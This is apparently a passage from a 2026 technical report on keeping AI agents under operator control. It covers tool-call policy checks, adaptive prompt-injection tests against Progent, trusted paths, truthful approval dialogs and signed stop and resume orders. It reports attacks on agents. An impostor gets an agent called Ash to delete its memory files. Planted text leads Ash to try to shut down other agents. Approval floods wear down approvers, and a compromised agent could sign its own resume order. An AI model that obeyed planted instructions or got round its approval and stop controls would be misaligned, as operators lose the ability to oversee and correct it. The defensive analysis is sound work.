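Many agents also send email, make payments and use other services through tools that a file sandbox does not control. Researchers have designed policy checks that sit between the model and these tools. Narisetty and colleagues, from the security company LaunchSafe, compare seven such systems. Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. FIDES labels data by how far the system should trust it, and FORGE checks actions against rules written in a logic language. The other three are Dual-LLM, Conseca and RTBAS.

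Some of these systems have impressive published results. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. However, Narisetty and colleagues note that such benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, which also made defences that try to recognise malicious text look strong. When other researchers designed attacks specifically against twelve of those defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

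Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. The attack targeted the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model, on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office-work tasks. They combined the first eight user tasks in each group with every planted goal and ran the whole experiment three times.

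| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean success of attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The office-work tasks don't help test the defence, because the model ignored the planted instructions even without it. The adaptive attack may also have been weak. The researchers think the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run stronger attacks that optimise the planted text automatically, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

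The share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% with no defence to 27.1% with Progent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the drop in completed tasks may be due to the small model, which also had to write the rules.

Some harms remain possible even if the checks work perfectly. An attacker may achieve a goal using only permitted actions, a case Narisetty and colleagues did not test. Checks on actions don't prevent a misleading summary, and data can leak through indirect signals that the system does not track. Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, so a policy cannot ban every action that such text influences.

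Progent's configuration in this test also leaves some control in-band. Ordinary code checks each action, but a language model can widen the rules after reading tool results that an attacker may have written. A recovery path would be safer if the operator set the outer limits and no model could relax them.

### What a denylist is good for

Denylists are still useful for catching common accidents. Checking a command against a short list takes almost no time, and an agent that makes a mistake will often write the usual form of the command. A rule that requires confirmation before the standard command for deleting a folder could prevent a serious loss, though it wouldn't stop every other way of deleting one. A refusal can also alert the user that the agent is trying something unexpected. These benefits are largest when a sandbox and restricted credentials limit the damage from commands the list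 doesn't catch.

A denylist cannot provide a recovery path, because it checks commands one at a time and permits any that aren't listed. An operator who has lost confidence in an agent needs to block its next action without knowing what that action will be. Adding commands to the list during an incident would require guessing the agent's next action, and a wrong guess would let the agent continue.

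An empty allowlist restrains an agent better than a denylist does. In Cursor, with the sandbox turned off, it makes every new action wait for a person's approval, however the agent words the command. This is useful for pausing an agent, but it doesn't stop programs that are already running or revoke keys that have been copied.

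## The secure attention key and the trusted path between person and machine

Making an agent wait for approval helps only if the request on the screen describes the real action and the operator's answer reaches the software that enforces it. People who shared computers faced much the same problem long before AI agents, because any program could display something that looked like part of the system. The solution was the trusted path, a channel between a person and a trusted component that other software can neither imitate nor intercept.

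### The false login screen

A login screen is only text and boxes, so an ordinary program can draw an exact copy. If someone leaves such a program running on a shared computer, the next user types a name and password into it. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes this attack on Windows, in which malware imitates the sign-in box, captures the password and lets the attacker sign in with the user's privileges. Being careful doesn't protect users, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the copy from the real one.

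The US Department of Defense addressed the problem in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, one of the security standards and guides known as *The Rainbow Books*. The criteria first appeared in August 1983, according to a companion guide from the National Computer Security Center, and the department adopted them as a standard in December 1985. They classify systems by the protection each gets from its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software responsible for enforcing the security policy.

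Classes up to B1 need no trusted path. Class B2 requires one for login, and only the user may start it. Class B3 also requires one whenever the user must be sure of reaching the trusted computing base, such as when changing security level, and either side may start it. The B3 path must also be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". According to the glossary, untrusted software cannot imitate a trusted path.

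The US government standard *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020) still includes a trusted-path control, whose text myctrl.tools reproduces. According to the control, the original trusted paths used a signal such as the BREAK key, which sends no characters that a program could fake. Later systems used key combinations that programs could not take over, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del.

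### How an attention key works

A secure attention key is a key or combination that the operating system reserves for itself. It works in four steps:

1. The operating system claims the combination before ordinary programs can. In Windows, a component called Winlogon registers Ctrl+Alt+Del while the computer starts up, as Microsoft's *How Interactive Logon Works* explains, so no other program can use it.
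2. The user presses the keys. The signal goes to the operating system before any application, and the operating system acts on it directly. A program that fills the whole screen has no chance to respond or to hide the key press.
3. The operating system either shows a screen that it controls or ends the programs that might be impostors. Windows shows a screen, and Linux ends programs.
4. The user types a password or gives an order, knowing which software will receive it.

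Windows keeps separate "desktops" for this purpose. Applications run on the default desktop, while Winlogon has a secure desktop and switches to it when someone presses Ctrl+Alt+Del. A false login program may be running on the default desktop, but it cannot monitor the secure one. The user's password goes from the secure desktop to the part of Windows that verifies identities. If the password is wrong, Windows stays on the secure desktop. Pressing the keys during a session brings up a Windows Security box. These details come from Microsoft's description of Windows Server 2003 and earlier versions.

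When someone presses the secure attention key on Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, kills every program that has the console open. The console is the system's main screen and keyboard. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, calls this an "undefeatable" way to remove anything posing as a login program. An administrator chooses the key combination, such as Ctrl+Alt+Pause. It works even when a program is reading raw keyboard signals, so it also kills the software that draws the graphical desktop, which then normally restarts.

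The Linux method can kill harmless programs too, because the kernel selects programs to kill based on what each one has open, regardless of what it has done. Morton found that mouse software held the console open by mistake. He also found that one Linux distribution's startup scripts attached the console to every background service they launched, so pressing the key on that distribution would have killed all of those services.

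Morton also mentions a claim that the Linux key is not a "true" attention key of the kind class C2 requires, but says he does not know why. The 1985 criteria do not require a trusted path at C2. The claim may have arisen because the key removes impostors but does not then open the clearly distinguishable channel to the trusted computing base that B3 requires.

Stopping an agent is closer to what Linux does, and approving an agent's action is closer to what Windows does. Both methods depend on users making a habit of pressing the keys even when a login screen is already showing, since that screen may be fake. Morton writes that people need to be taught this. Windows administrators can drop the requirement, which helps people who struggle to press three keys at once, but Microsoft warns that doing so exposes users to the password attack again.

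### What the key assumes

An attention key is only as trustworthy as the software that responds to it. On Linux, only the superuser, the account with full control of the machine, can reassign the key combination, so an agent running with superuser rights could disable it. Attackers who control the kernel don't need to reassign the key, because they can decide what happens when someone presses it. The 1985 criteria require a B3 trusted computing base to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse and test. A modern general-purpose kernel is far too large to meet that last condition.

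The hardware must also be trustworthy. The key press must travel from a genuine keyboard to the kernel, and the kernel's output must reach a genuine screen. If someone fits a recording device between the keyboard and the computer, the secure desktop cannot protect the password.

The key assures the user that they have reached the real operating system, but it doesn't identify the user, since anyone within reach of the keyboard can press it. Windows then requires a password or smart card. Linux kills the programs without checking who pressed the key, so physical access is the only proof of authority. That may be enough for an order to stop, but not for an order to resume work or release a payment.

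### Why a remote agent needs a different path

When Summer Yue ran to her Mac mini and killed OpenClaw's processes, she did by hand roughly what Linux's secure attention key does. Her phone had no equivalent. An attention key on the phone could have assured her that she was dealing with the phone's own operating system, but her order would still have had to pass through a chat service and OpenClaw's harness.

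The original mechanism is tied to a single computer. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Windows startup*, Winlogon's desktops belong to an object that represents that computer's physical screen, keyboard and mouse. An agent on a rented server may have no screen or keyboard. If it runs as a background service with no console open, even pressing the Linux secure attention key on that server would not stop it.

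The agent's work may also extend beyond one machine. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single task can set off a cascade of actions across several services and other agents. An agent arranging a trip might use an airline's website, a calendar and a payment service. Killing its process on the server would not cancel a booking the airline had already accepted or revoke a payment token another agent held. Each of those systems has its own kernel, and no single kernel can stop the whole task.

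A remote trusted path therefore needs one or more enforcement points that cover everything the agent can affect. It also needs a substitute for the keyboard cable, such as a digital signature on the order. The operator still needs a trustworthy device for giving the order, and researchers have used formal proofs to work out which devices suffice. The 1985 conditions remain good tests for any such design. The path is not trusted if the agent can imitate the control screen or answer on the operator's behalf, or if the operator cannot tell the control channel from an ordinary chat.

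### What the operator sees

A trusted path must carry the operator's order to a trusted component and return a true account of what the agent is doing to the operator. The 1985 criteria already included some of this by requiring a class B2 system to notify users immediately when their security level changes during a session and to display their full security label on request.

An operator can stop an agent without such an account, but approving a payment or letting a stopped agent continue is safe only if the information on the screen is accurate. Many agents write that information themselves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that sending the approval request to the operator's phone protects the operator's response but not the text of the request. If the agent wrote the request, the operator is approving a description that may not match the action.

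### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the missing property a name and a definition. Researchers have already made approval dialogs misdescribe actions, and Weng argues that the agent should not write these dialogs at all. A mediator, a trusted program between the agent and the rest of the computer, should observe the real action and describe it. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

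1. Truthful rendering: the mediator produces the description from the action itself and never from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security. Examples are connections to other computers, running downloaded code, reading credentials, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project folder.
3. Trusted path: the agent cannot draw on or cover the approval screen, and cannot answer for the operator.
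4. Binding to execution: approval for one action cannot authorise a different one.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where it is called "what you see is what you sign". A person who signs an electronic contract signs a string of data, and the document on the screen has to match that data. Hardware wallets, small devices for authorising cryptocurrency payments, enforce this with their own screens. A protected chip sends the payment details straight to the screen, so a compromised computer cannot alter them on the way. European payment rules contain a related requirement, which Kodathala and colleagues also take as a model. The payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

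Weng gives two reasons why agents are harder to handle than wallets. The first is that the component that writes the description is itself untrusted in many agents, whereas with a wallet the untrusted part is the computer next to the device. The second is that the raw data is harder to interpret. A payment consists of an amount and a recipient, which most people understand, but the operating system may receive an agent's action as a request to start a program with a list of arguments, and the mediator has to work out what that will do.

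No decoder can do this for every action. Weng's example is a compiled program, whose effects may be impossible to establish by inspection. The same limit applies to filters that try to predict what a command will do. Weng therefore also defines a weaker, achievable version of consent integrity, relative to a particular analyser. The mediator must report every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify something, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs after approval although the mediator neither disclosed the danger nor marked the action.

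### From a raw event to a readable request

Suppose an operator asks an agent to put a finished report where colleagues can find it, and the agent decides to copy the file into a shared folder. Under Weng's design, a mediator might process this harmless action as follows:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw event | Start the program `/usr/bin/cp` in the folder `/work/project`, with the arguments `report.pdf` and `../shared/` |
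| Full file names | From `/work/project/report.pdf` to `/work/shared/report.pdf` |
| Facts | Reads one project file, writes one file outside the project, replaces no existing file, uses no network connection or credentials |
| Operator's display | Copy "report.pdf" to the folder "/work/shared", which is outside the project |
| Agent's explanation, marked as unverified | Sharing the final report with the team |

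The mediator also computes a hash of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes. The operator reads the request and approves it. Just before the copy, the mediator computes the hash again and allows the action only if the two hashes match. The hash must cover everything the display relied on. If it covered only the command, the contents of the report could change after approval and the hash would still match.

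Even in this simple case, the raw event lacks some useful facts. For example, another company may be able to read the shared folder. The operator might know that, but the mediator receives only the folder name. Requests to a tool with a narrow purpose are easier to describe. A request to an email tool has separate fields for the recipients, subject and attachments, so trusted code can display them without having to interpret a shell command.

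### Weng's prototype and its results

The prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It analyses actions, writes the descriptions and binds each approval to the hash of an action. If a command runs a script, the prototype also reads the script. It tracks where files came from so it can warn the operator when a command would run a downloaded file. Actions it classifies as harmless run without a prompt.

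The prototype lacks two parts of the design, which are intercepting actions in the operating system and a trusted path to the operator. Weng acknowledges assuming both. The experiments therefore test whether the descriptions would be good enough if the rest of the system worked.

Weng ran the analyser on two public collections of commands. GTFOBins, which documents ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, yielded 1,330 test commands. The tldr collection has 28,798 examples of normal use.

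| Prototype's response | Documented misuse | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Lets it pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Weng reports that the prototype flagged 90% of the misuse, but in about two-thirds of those cases it warned only that it could not interpret the command. It gave the same warning for 87% of normal commands. An operator who saw this warning that often would learn little from it and would probably start approving commands without reading. Warnings that name a danger are more useful, since they were over three times as common for misuse as for normal commands.

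The normal-use figures probably overstate the number of prompts in everyday work. The tldr examples come from 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while a coding agent mostly uses a few common ones. The prototype marked 83.4% of all the normal examples "uninspectable" only because the tool was not on its list of trusted programs. An operator could add the tools that a project needs.

The trusted list also accounts for the misuse that got through, since all 133 missed commands used a program on it. Of these, 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight did simple things like creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could become dangerous if a later command used them, and the prototype is supposed to catch that later step. The remaining 21 were clearer failures, in which a trusted program had capabilities that the analyser did not cover. A longer list would reduce the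 prompts but let more misuse through, and a shorter one would do the reverse. Weng concludes that any mediator of this kind must choose a balance between the two. Broad entries in command allowlists create the same difficulty.

On a smaller set of 22 harmful actions, the prototype did much better, fully explaining 17 and marking the other five as uninspectable. A comparison system that trusted the agent's own descriptions approved all 22. The prototype also refused all three attempts to substitute a different action after approval. But Weng wrote both the analyser and these tests, and warns against relying on the perfect scores. An earlier version also missed nothing in Weng's own tests but let common kinds of misuse through. Later checks for risky file writes and credential access cut the misses on GTFOBins from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng expects this work to continue indefinitely as people find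 new cases.

### Whether a true display leads to better decisions

Weng did not test people or live agents, so the results do not show whether a truthful description would change anyone's decision. Kodathala and colleagues come closer to testing this. In their design, a gateway on a separate computer builds an approval card from the exact tool call. Different actions must produce different cards, and any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.

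In one set of experiments, 15 current language models approved or refused actions proposed by an agent. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a card written by the gateway. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Using a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer, which suggests that most of the gain came from changing who wrote the text. The comparison didn't include an agent that had taken over that computer, and protecting against such an agent is the main reason to use a second device.

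Models may read approval cards more patiently than people do, and Kodathala and colleagues make no claims about human behaviour. When they simulated a human approver who could tire of repeated requests, an agent that sent a flood of requests got a harmful one through in 45% to 60% of trials, even with the trusted card. Asking less often would help, but *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes the right threshold for asking as an open question.

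A truthful description of one action can also leave out what the operator needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent reads a confidential budget in the morning and emails a project update to a supplier in the afternoon. Even if the approval card showed the correct recipient and the full text of the email, the operator might not notice that one figure came from the budget. A mediator that kept a history of the task could show where the figure came from, but only if it identified the connection as important.

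## Signed operator orders: proving who is speaking

An accurate approval screen shows operators what they are approving, but the software that receives their answer must also verify who sent it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in early 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents running on isolated servers. One researcher took over an agent by pretending to be its owner.

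The agent, Ash, ran on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and received messages through Discord. It refused the researcher's requests for information about other people and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". In the same chat, Ash noticed that the account's user ID did not match Chris's and refused again. In a new private chat, it had no record of the earlier exchange, and it inferred from the name and the tone of the messages that its owner was writing.

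Ash followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders Ash obeyed, although their screenshot shows it only preparing one. The case shows that an agent may check an identity properly in one conversation and skip the check in the next, but a single case can't establish how often impersonation succeeds.

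### Names, account IDs and signatures

Discord users can change their display names at will, so a display name doesn't prove who is speaking. Discord also assigns each account a permanent user ID. To use Chris's ID, an impostor would have to get into Chris's account. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, which would probably have exposed this impostor. However, the model would still have to compare the IDs, and these agents could edit their own instruction files.

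Ordinary code can also misidentify a sender if it checks the wrong identifier. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Nextcloud Talk. The harness compared each sender with a list of authorised people, but accepted a match on either the permanent ID or the display name. Anyone could pass the check by adopting a listed name, until the developers removed name matching.

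Even a correct ID check relies on the chat service to identify the sender accurately, and the ID has no meaning on other services. A digital signature avoids both problems. The receiving software can verify a signed order whether it arrives by chat, email or a web page. The service that carries the order can delay or lose it, but cannot forge or change it without detection.

### How a signature works

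The operator's device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign orders. Anyone with the public key can verify the signatures, and publishing that key is safe because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

Toy numbers show how this works in RSA, a widely used signature method. Let the private key be 7 and the public key be the pair 3 and 33. Suppose an order has the hash, or short fingerprint, 4. To sign it, the device raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

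The verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the order's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the order and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still produces 4 and the verifier rejects the order. With numbers this small, a forger could find the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys typically use a number more than 600 digits long, which no known method can factor in practice on today's computers.

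A valid signature proves only that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this data. The order itself has to include the information that shows it is recent and meant for this agent.

### One signed order

Suppose the operator in the earlier mailbox example has stopped the agent and repaired its context, and now wants it to resume without permission to delete anything. A signed order could contain these fields:

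| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | operator-1 | Identifies the public key that the verifier should use |
| Target agent | mailbox-agent-7 | Prevents use of the order on another agent |
| Action | Resume | Names the one act that the order permits |
| Scope | Read and label mail only | Limits the agent after it resumes |
| Issue time | 14:00 | Shows when the order takes effect |
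| Expiry | 14:05 | Limits how long a copy remains useful |
| Single-use number | 90417 | Prevents a second use before expiry |

The signature covers all seven fields. A real single-use number would be much longer, so that two orders never share one by accident.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes signed tokens with similar fields: an intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Its tokens prove an agent's identity to the services it uses. An operator's order is sent to the agent rather than by it, but needs the same protection against reuse.

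An attacker can change any field that the signature doesn't cover. Kasselman and colleagues give an example from HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests. One component covers a request's path but not its method or destination host, so the signer has to include those separately. In the mailbox order, an unsigned scope field would let an attacker restore the permission to delete while the signature stayed valid.

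### Four orders at the verifier

The verifier starts with a list of public keys and the actions each may order, which the operator has set up in advance. It must not accept a new key just because an order includes one, since an impostor could sign with a key of their own. The following table shows its checks on the genuine order and three bad ones:

| Check | Genuine order at 14:01 | Same order replayed at 14:03 | Scope altered to allow deletion | Order for calendar-agent-2 |
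|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer may order this action | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signature matches all fields | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Target is this agent | Pass | Pass | Not checked | Fail |
| Time is within the limits | Pass | Pass | Not checked | Not checked |
| Number is unused | Pass | Fail | Not checked | Not checked |
| Result | Agent resumes | Refused | Refused | Refused |

In a replay, an attacker reuses a genuine old message to produce a new effect. If the operator stopped the mailbox agent again at 14:02, a successful replay at 14:03 would undo that stop, even though the attacker had never seen the private key. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker can resend a message without reading it.

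The verifier needs to store each single-use number only until its order expires, because any later copy will fail the time check. It has to check and record the number in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together might both pass. If several servers verify orders for the same agent, they need a shared record of used numbers.

Recovery can break this protection. If the operator restores the verifier from an old backup, the record of recent numbers may be lost, and orders that have not yet expired become usable again. An agent that can set the verifier's clock back can also make expired orders usable. The clock and the record must therefore be outside the agent's reach and separate from the backups.

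*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses a sequence number instead. Each signed tool request carries the current number of the agent's stored state, and an enforcement point rejects any request whose number doesn't match. This works without a clock and suits tool requests, which should apply to one particular state. It suits stop orders less well, because the agent may complete another step before the order arrives, and the order's number would then be out of date.

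### Why the model cannot be the verifier

If the harness passes a signed order to the model with a note that the signature is valid, the model is still only reading a claim, and an attacker who can plant text can write the same note. In Munirathinam's experiment, a claim that the server owner had given permission was usually enough to make GPT-4o carry on.

Ordinary code at an enforcement point has to verify operator orders and block the action if a check fails. If a stop order is valid, the same code blocks further actions without consulting the model. Giving the model a verification tool isn't enough, because a model whose reasoning is compromised could ignore a failed check or never run one.

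Kasselman and colleagues apply this principle to approvals. An agent may ask its user to confirm an action on screen, but it must not treat the click as sufficient authorisation. The approval has to lead to a grant from an authorisation server, a separate system that decides what access the agent gets. The service that performs the action can then verify the grant.

Rajagopalan and Rao likewise let the model propose operations and have code outside the model check them. Their enforcement points also ensure that each instruction derived from an earlier one can lose permissions but never gain them. If the original instruction allows an agent to read and send mail, and the agent derives an instruction to read and delete mail, the new instruction permits only reading.

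They present this as a theorem, and it follows almost directly from keeping only the permissions common to both instructions. Its practical value depends on whether the original limits were right. If those limits allowed deletion, a hijacked agent could still delete the wrong messages. Rajagopalan and Rao also report detecting every attack in their tests with no false alarms. This is only weak evidence of protection against adaptive attacks, because the tests used representative attacks and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they built on.

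### Proving identity and authorising an act

A signature may prove that an order came from Maria without proving that she had the authority to give it. She may be allowed to stop the mailbox agent but not to approve its payments. Even if she can approve payments, her login this morning does not show that she approved a particular payment this afternoon. The verifier therefore needs a record of which acts each person may authorise, and the signed order has to specify the act.

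Existing systems identify people much better than they check the limits of an agent's authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a November 2026 assessment of government infrastructure by World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer. She rated national ID systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, and the means of establishing whom an agent acts for as partial. She said the means of confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority were still "to be built".

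OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password, must also handle this difference. After a user approves access, the authorisation server gives the agent a token to use with other services. Kasselman and colleagues warn that such a token can usually support many transactions, so someone who finds one in a log file might use it to start a new payment for a larger amount. They recommend transaction tokens within a service's internal systems because these tie permission to one transaction and its details.

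A login can also hide who acted. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains that some consumer agents collect a customer's password and one-time code and sign in as that customer. To the website, this looks like an ordinary human login. If an agent could sign in to its own control panel this way, it could order itself to resume, and the log would attribute the order to the operator.

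### Stolen keys and signing tools

Anyone who copies the operator's private key can sign new orders with new numbers and current times. These orders will pass every check in the table above, because those checks only detect misuse of old orders. The thief can impersonate the operator from any computer and authorise any act the key permits, until the verifier stops accepting the key.

An agent doesn't need to copy a private key if it can use a tool that signs on request. Suppose the key can't leave a protected chip, but any program on the operator's computer can request a signature from that chip. A compromised agent on that computer could submit its own resume order and receive a genuine signature. Cutting off the agent's access prevents new signatures, but orders already signed remain valid until they expire, which is another reason for short expiry times.

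The same distinction limits what an agent's own signature can prove. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, the agent signs the instructions it derives from the user's request, which shows that nobody has altered them since. But if the agent has followed planted text, its signature on the resulting instruction will still be valid, so protection in that case has to come from the limits on permissions.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to credentials, partly so that planted text cannot cause it to disclose them. An operator's signing key needs stricter separation, so that the harness and the agent's commands cannot use it either. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, agents had unrestricted command lines and some had administrator rights, so a signature made with a key stored on one of those machines would have been weak evidence that the operator sent the order.

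It helps if signing tools require a person to be present. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, as saying that with only a passkey or password, nobody can know whether the human or the agent authorised an act. A passkey is a private key that a device or password manager uses to sign logins.

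Forrest's company sells face verification, and his claim is too strong for a passkey on a separate device that signs only after a fingerprint or PIN. But he is right that a successful login is not approval of a specific act. Attestation, a device's signed evidence about its key or software, can show that the key is in protected hardware but not that the person understood the order.

Using different keys for different orders limits the damage if one is stolen. If one key can only stop an agent and another can only restart it, a thief with the stop key can interrupt work but not take control. The operator also needs a way to cancel and replace a lost key, and that replacement process can become the easiest part of the system to attack.

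### A forged stop and a forged restart

An operator has reason to require stronger proof for a restart order than for a stop order. A forged stop makes the agent unavailable, but a forged restart can put a compromised agent back to work with its credentials, perhaps under new instructions from the forger. Stronger proof reduces forgery, but it also makes genuine orders slower and more likely to fail, and a delay is much worse when the operator is trying to stop the agent.

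Let *F* be the expected number of forged orders accepted in a year and *c* the harm from each. Let *L* be the expected number of genuine orders that fail or arrive too late in a year, and *d* the harm from each. The expected yearly harm is *F* × *c* + *L* × *d*.

Suppose an operator issues ten genuine stops and ten genuine restarts a year (all figures here are invented). A forged stop costs $1,000 in lost work, while a late genuine stop costs $50,000 because damage continues. A forged restart costs $1,000,000, while a late genuine restart costs $1,000 in idle time.

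For each kind of order, assume an average of 0.5 accepted forgeries a year if an account login is enough, and 0.05 if the order needs a signature. If it needs two signers, whose keys are stolen independently, the average is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025 a year. With logins, 1% of genuine orders don't arrive in time. Each signer is unavailable 5% of the time, so an order that needs two signers is late about 10% of the time.

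| Proof required | Forged orders (*F*) | Late genuine orders (*L*) | Yearly cost for stops | Yearly cost for restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5,500 | $500,100 |
| One signature | 0.05 | 0.5 | $25,050 | $50,500 |
| Two signatures | 0.0025 | 1 | $50,003 | $3,500 |

The login is cheapest for stops and two signatures are cheapest for restarts. In general, a stronger proof is worth requiring when the forgeries it prevents cost more than the delays it adds. If *F* falls from *F*₁ to *F*₂ and *L* rises from *L*₁ to *L*₂, the condition is:

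*c* / *d* > (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*F*₁ − *F*₂)

For the move from one signature to two, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 0.0475, or about 10.5, so a second signer is worthwhile if a forged order does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a late one. That ratio of harms is 1,000 for restarts and 0.02 for stops.

A second signer helps only if the two keys are kept apart. If both are on the same laptop, one theft captures both, and *F* stays at 0.05. Restarts would then cost $51,000 a year, slightly more than with one signature, because the second signer adds delay but no protection. A second signer also adds little protection if both people approve whatever appears on the same false screen.

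### Easy stops and sabotage

If stop orders require only weak proof of who sent them, saboteurs can easily forge them. Someone could halt a competitor's agent every hour, or stop an agent that watches a network for intruders just before breaking in. In the KILLBENCH experiments, a direct stop command on a web page, with no proof of who sent it, kept GPT-5.2 from completing almost any harmless task.

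Shapira and colleagues report that a researcher, without impersonating the owner, confronted Ash over a real privacy violation and kept demanding larger concessions. Ash eventually agreed to leave the Discord server and turned away other users, until Chris told it to stay. In another case, a non-owner planted instructions in a shared document that led Ash to try to shut down other agents. A system that accepts stop orders from other agents therefore has to consider that those agents may be compromised.

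Sabotage could make one signature cheaper than a login for stops. Under the illustrative figures, if a signature still prevents nine out of ten forgeries, this happens once the login would let through more than about 22 forged stops a year. At the original rate of forgery, it happens if each false stop costs more than about $44,000. A false stop might easily cost more than that for an agent that monitors patients or controls machinery, and stopping such an agent halfway through a job could itself be dangerous.

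A false stop also creates the work of restarting the agent. A strict restart rule makes sabotage more effective, because each false stop takes up the time of two signers. An operator can reduce this harm by limiting what a weakly authenticated stop can do. It might hold new actions for one agent while leaving its memory and credentials intact. Stopping every agent in a company, cancelling keys or deleting files would need a signature, because those acts are harder to reverse.

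The operator could also require a signature from any account that has issued several false stops. These measures keep emergency stops easy without letting everyone shut down everything. Letting the agent resume automatically after a short pause would be riskier, since a compromised agent would only need to wait. Signatures don't help if a stop order never arrives, so the enforcement point also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the operator.

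### Standards and products in 2026

The basic tools for signed orders already exist. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and HTTP Message Signatures is a published standard. Level 3 of Web Authentication, the standard that lets websites use passkeys, became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026, according to a FIDO Alliance notice by its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar. The alliance is an industry group that develops passkey standards. The rules for applying these tools to agents are mostly still proposals.

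In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group plans to define how users can authorise agents without exposing their credentials, and how services can verify that an agent is acting for a user within set limits. A separate group is working on payments, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing their specifications.

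The IETF work is also unfinished. By 9 September 2026, a working group on software identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's IETF status page. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but does not make it a standard. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose combining several OAuth extensions to record a user's consent and track authority as it passes from one agent to another.

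Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth group's discussion of a proposal doesn't make it a standard. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). Identifying agents was still a recurring problem in several sessions at the IETF's November meeting (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

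NIST, the US standards agency, published ten design principles for agent identity in October. They call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for an action log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

Companies are already selling products based on some of this work. Descope's Envoy, announced in November, ties an agent's session to the agent's key and can prompt a customer to approve a sensitive action by phone. It supports the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and Sierra had published only as draft 0.1 a month earlier. Help Net Security names GoFundMe and GoodRx among the launch and design partners, but this does not show that customers are using the system.

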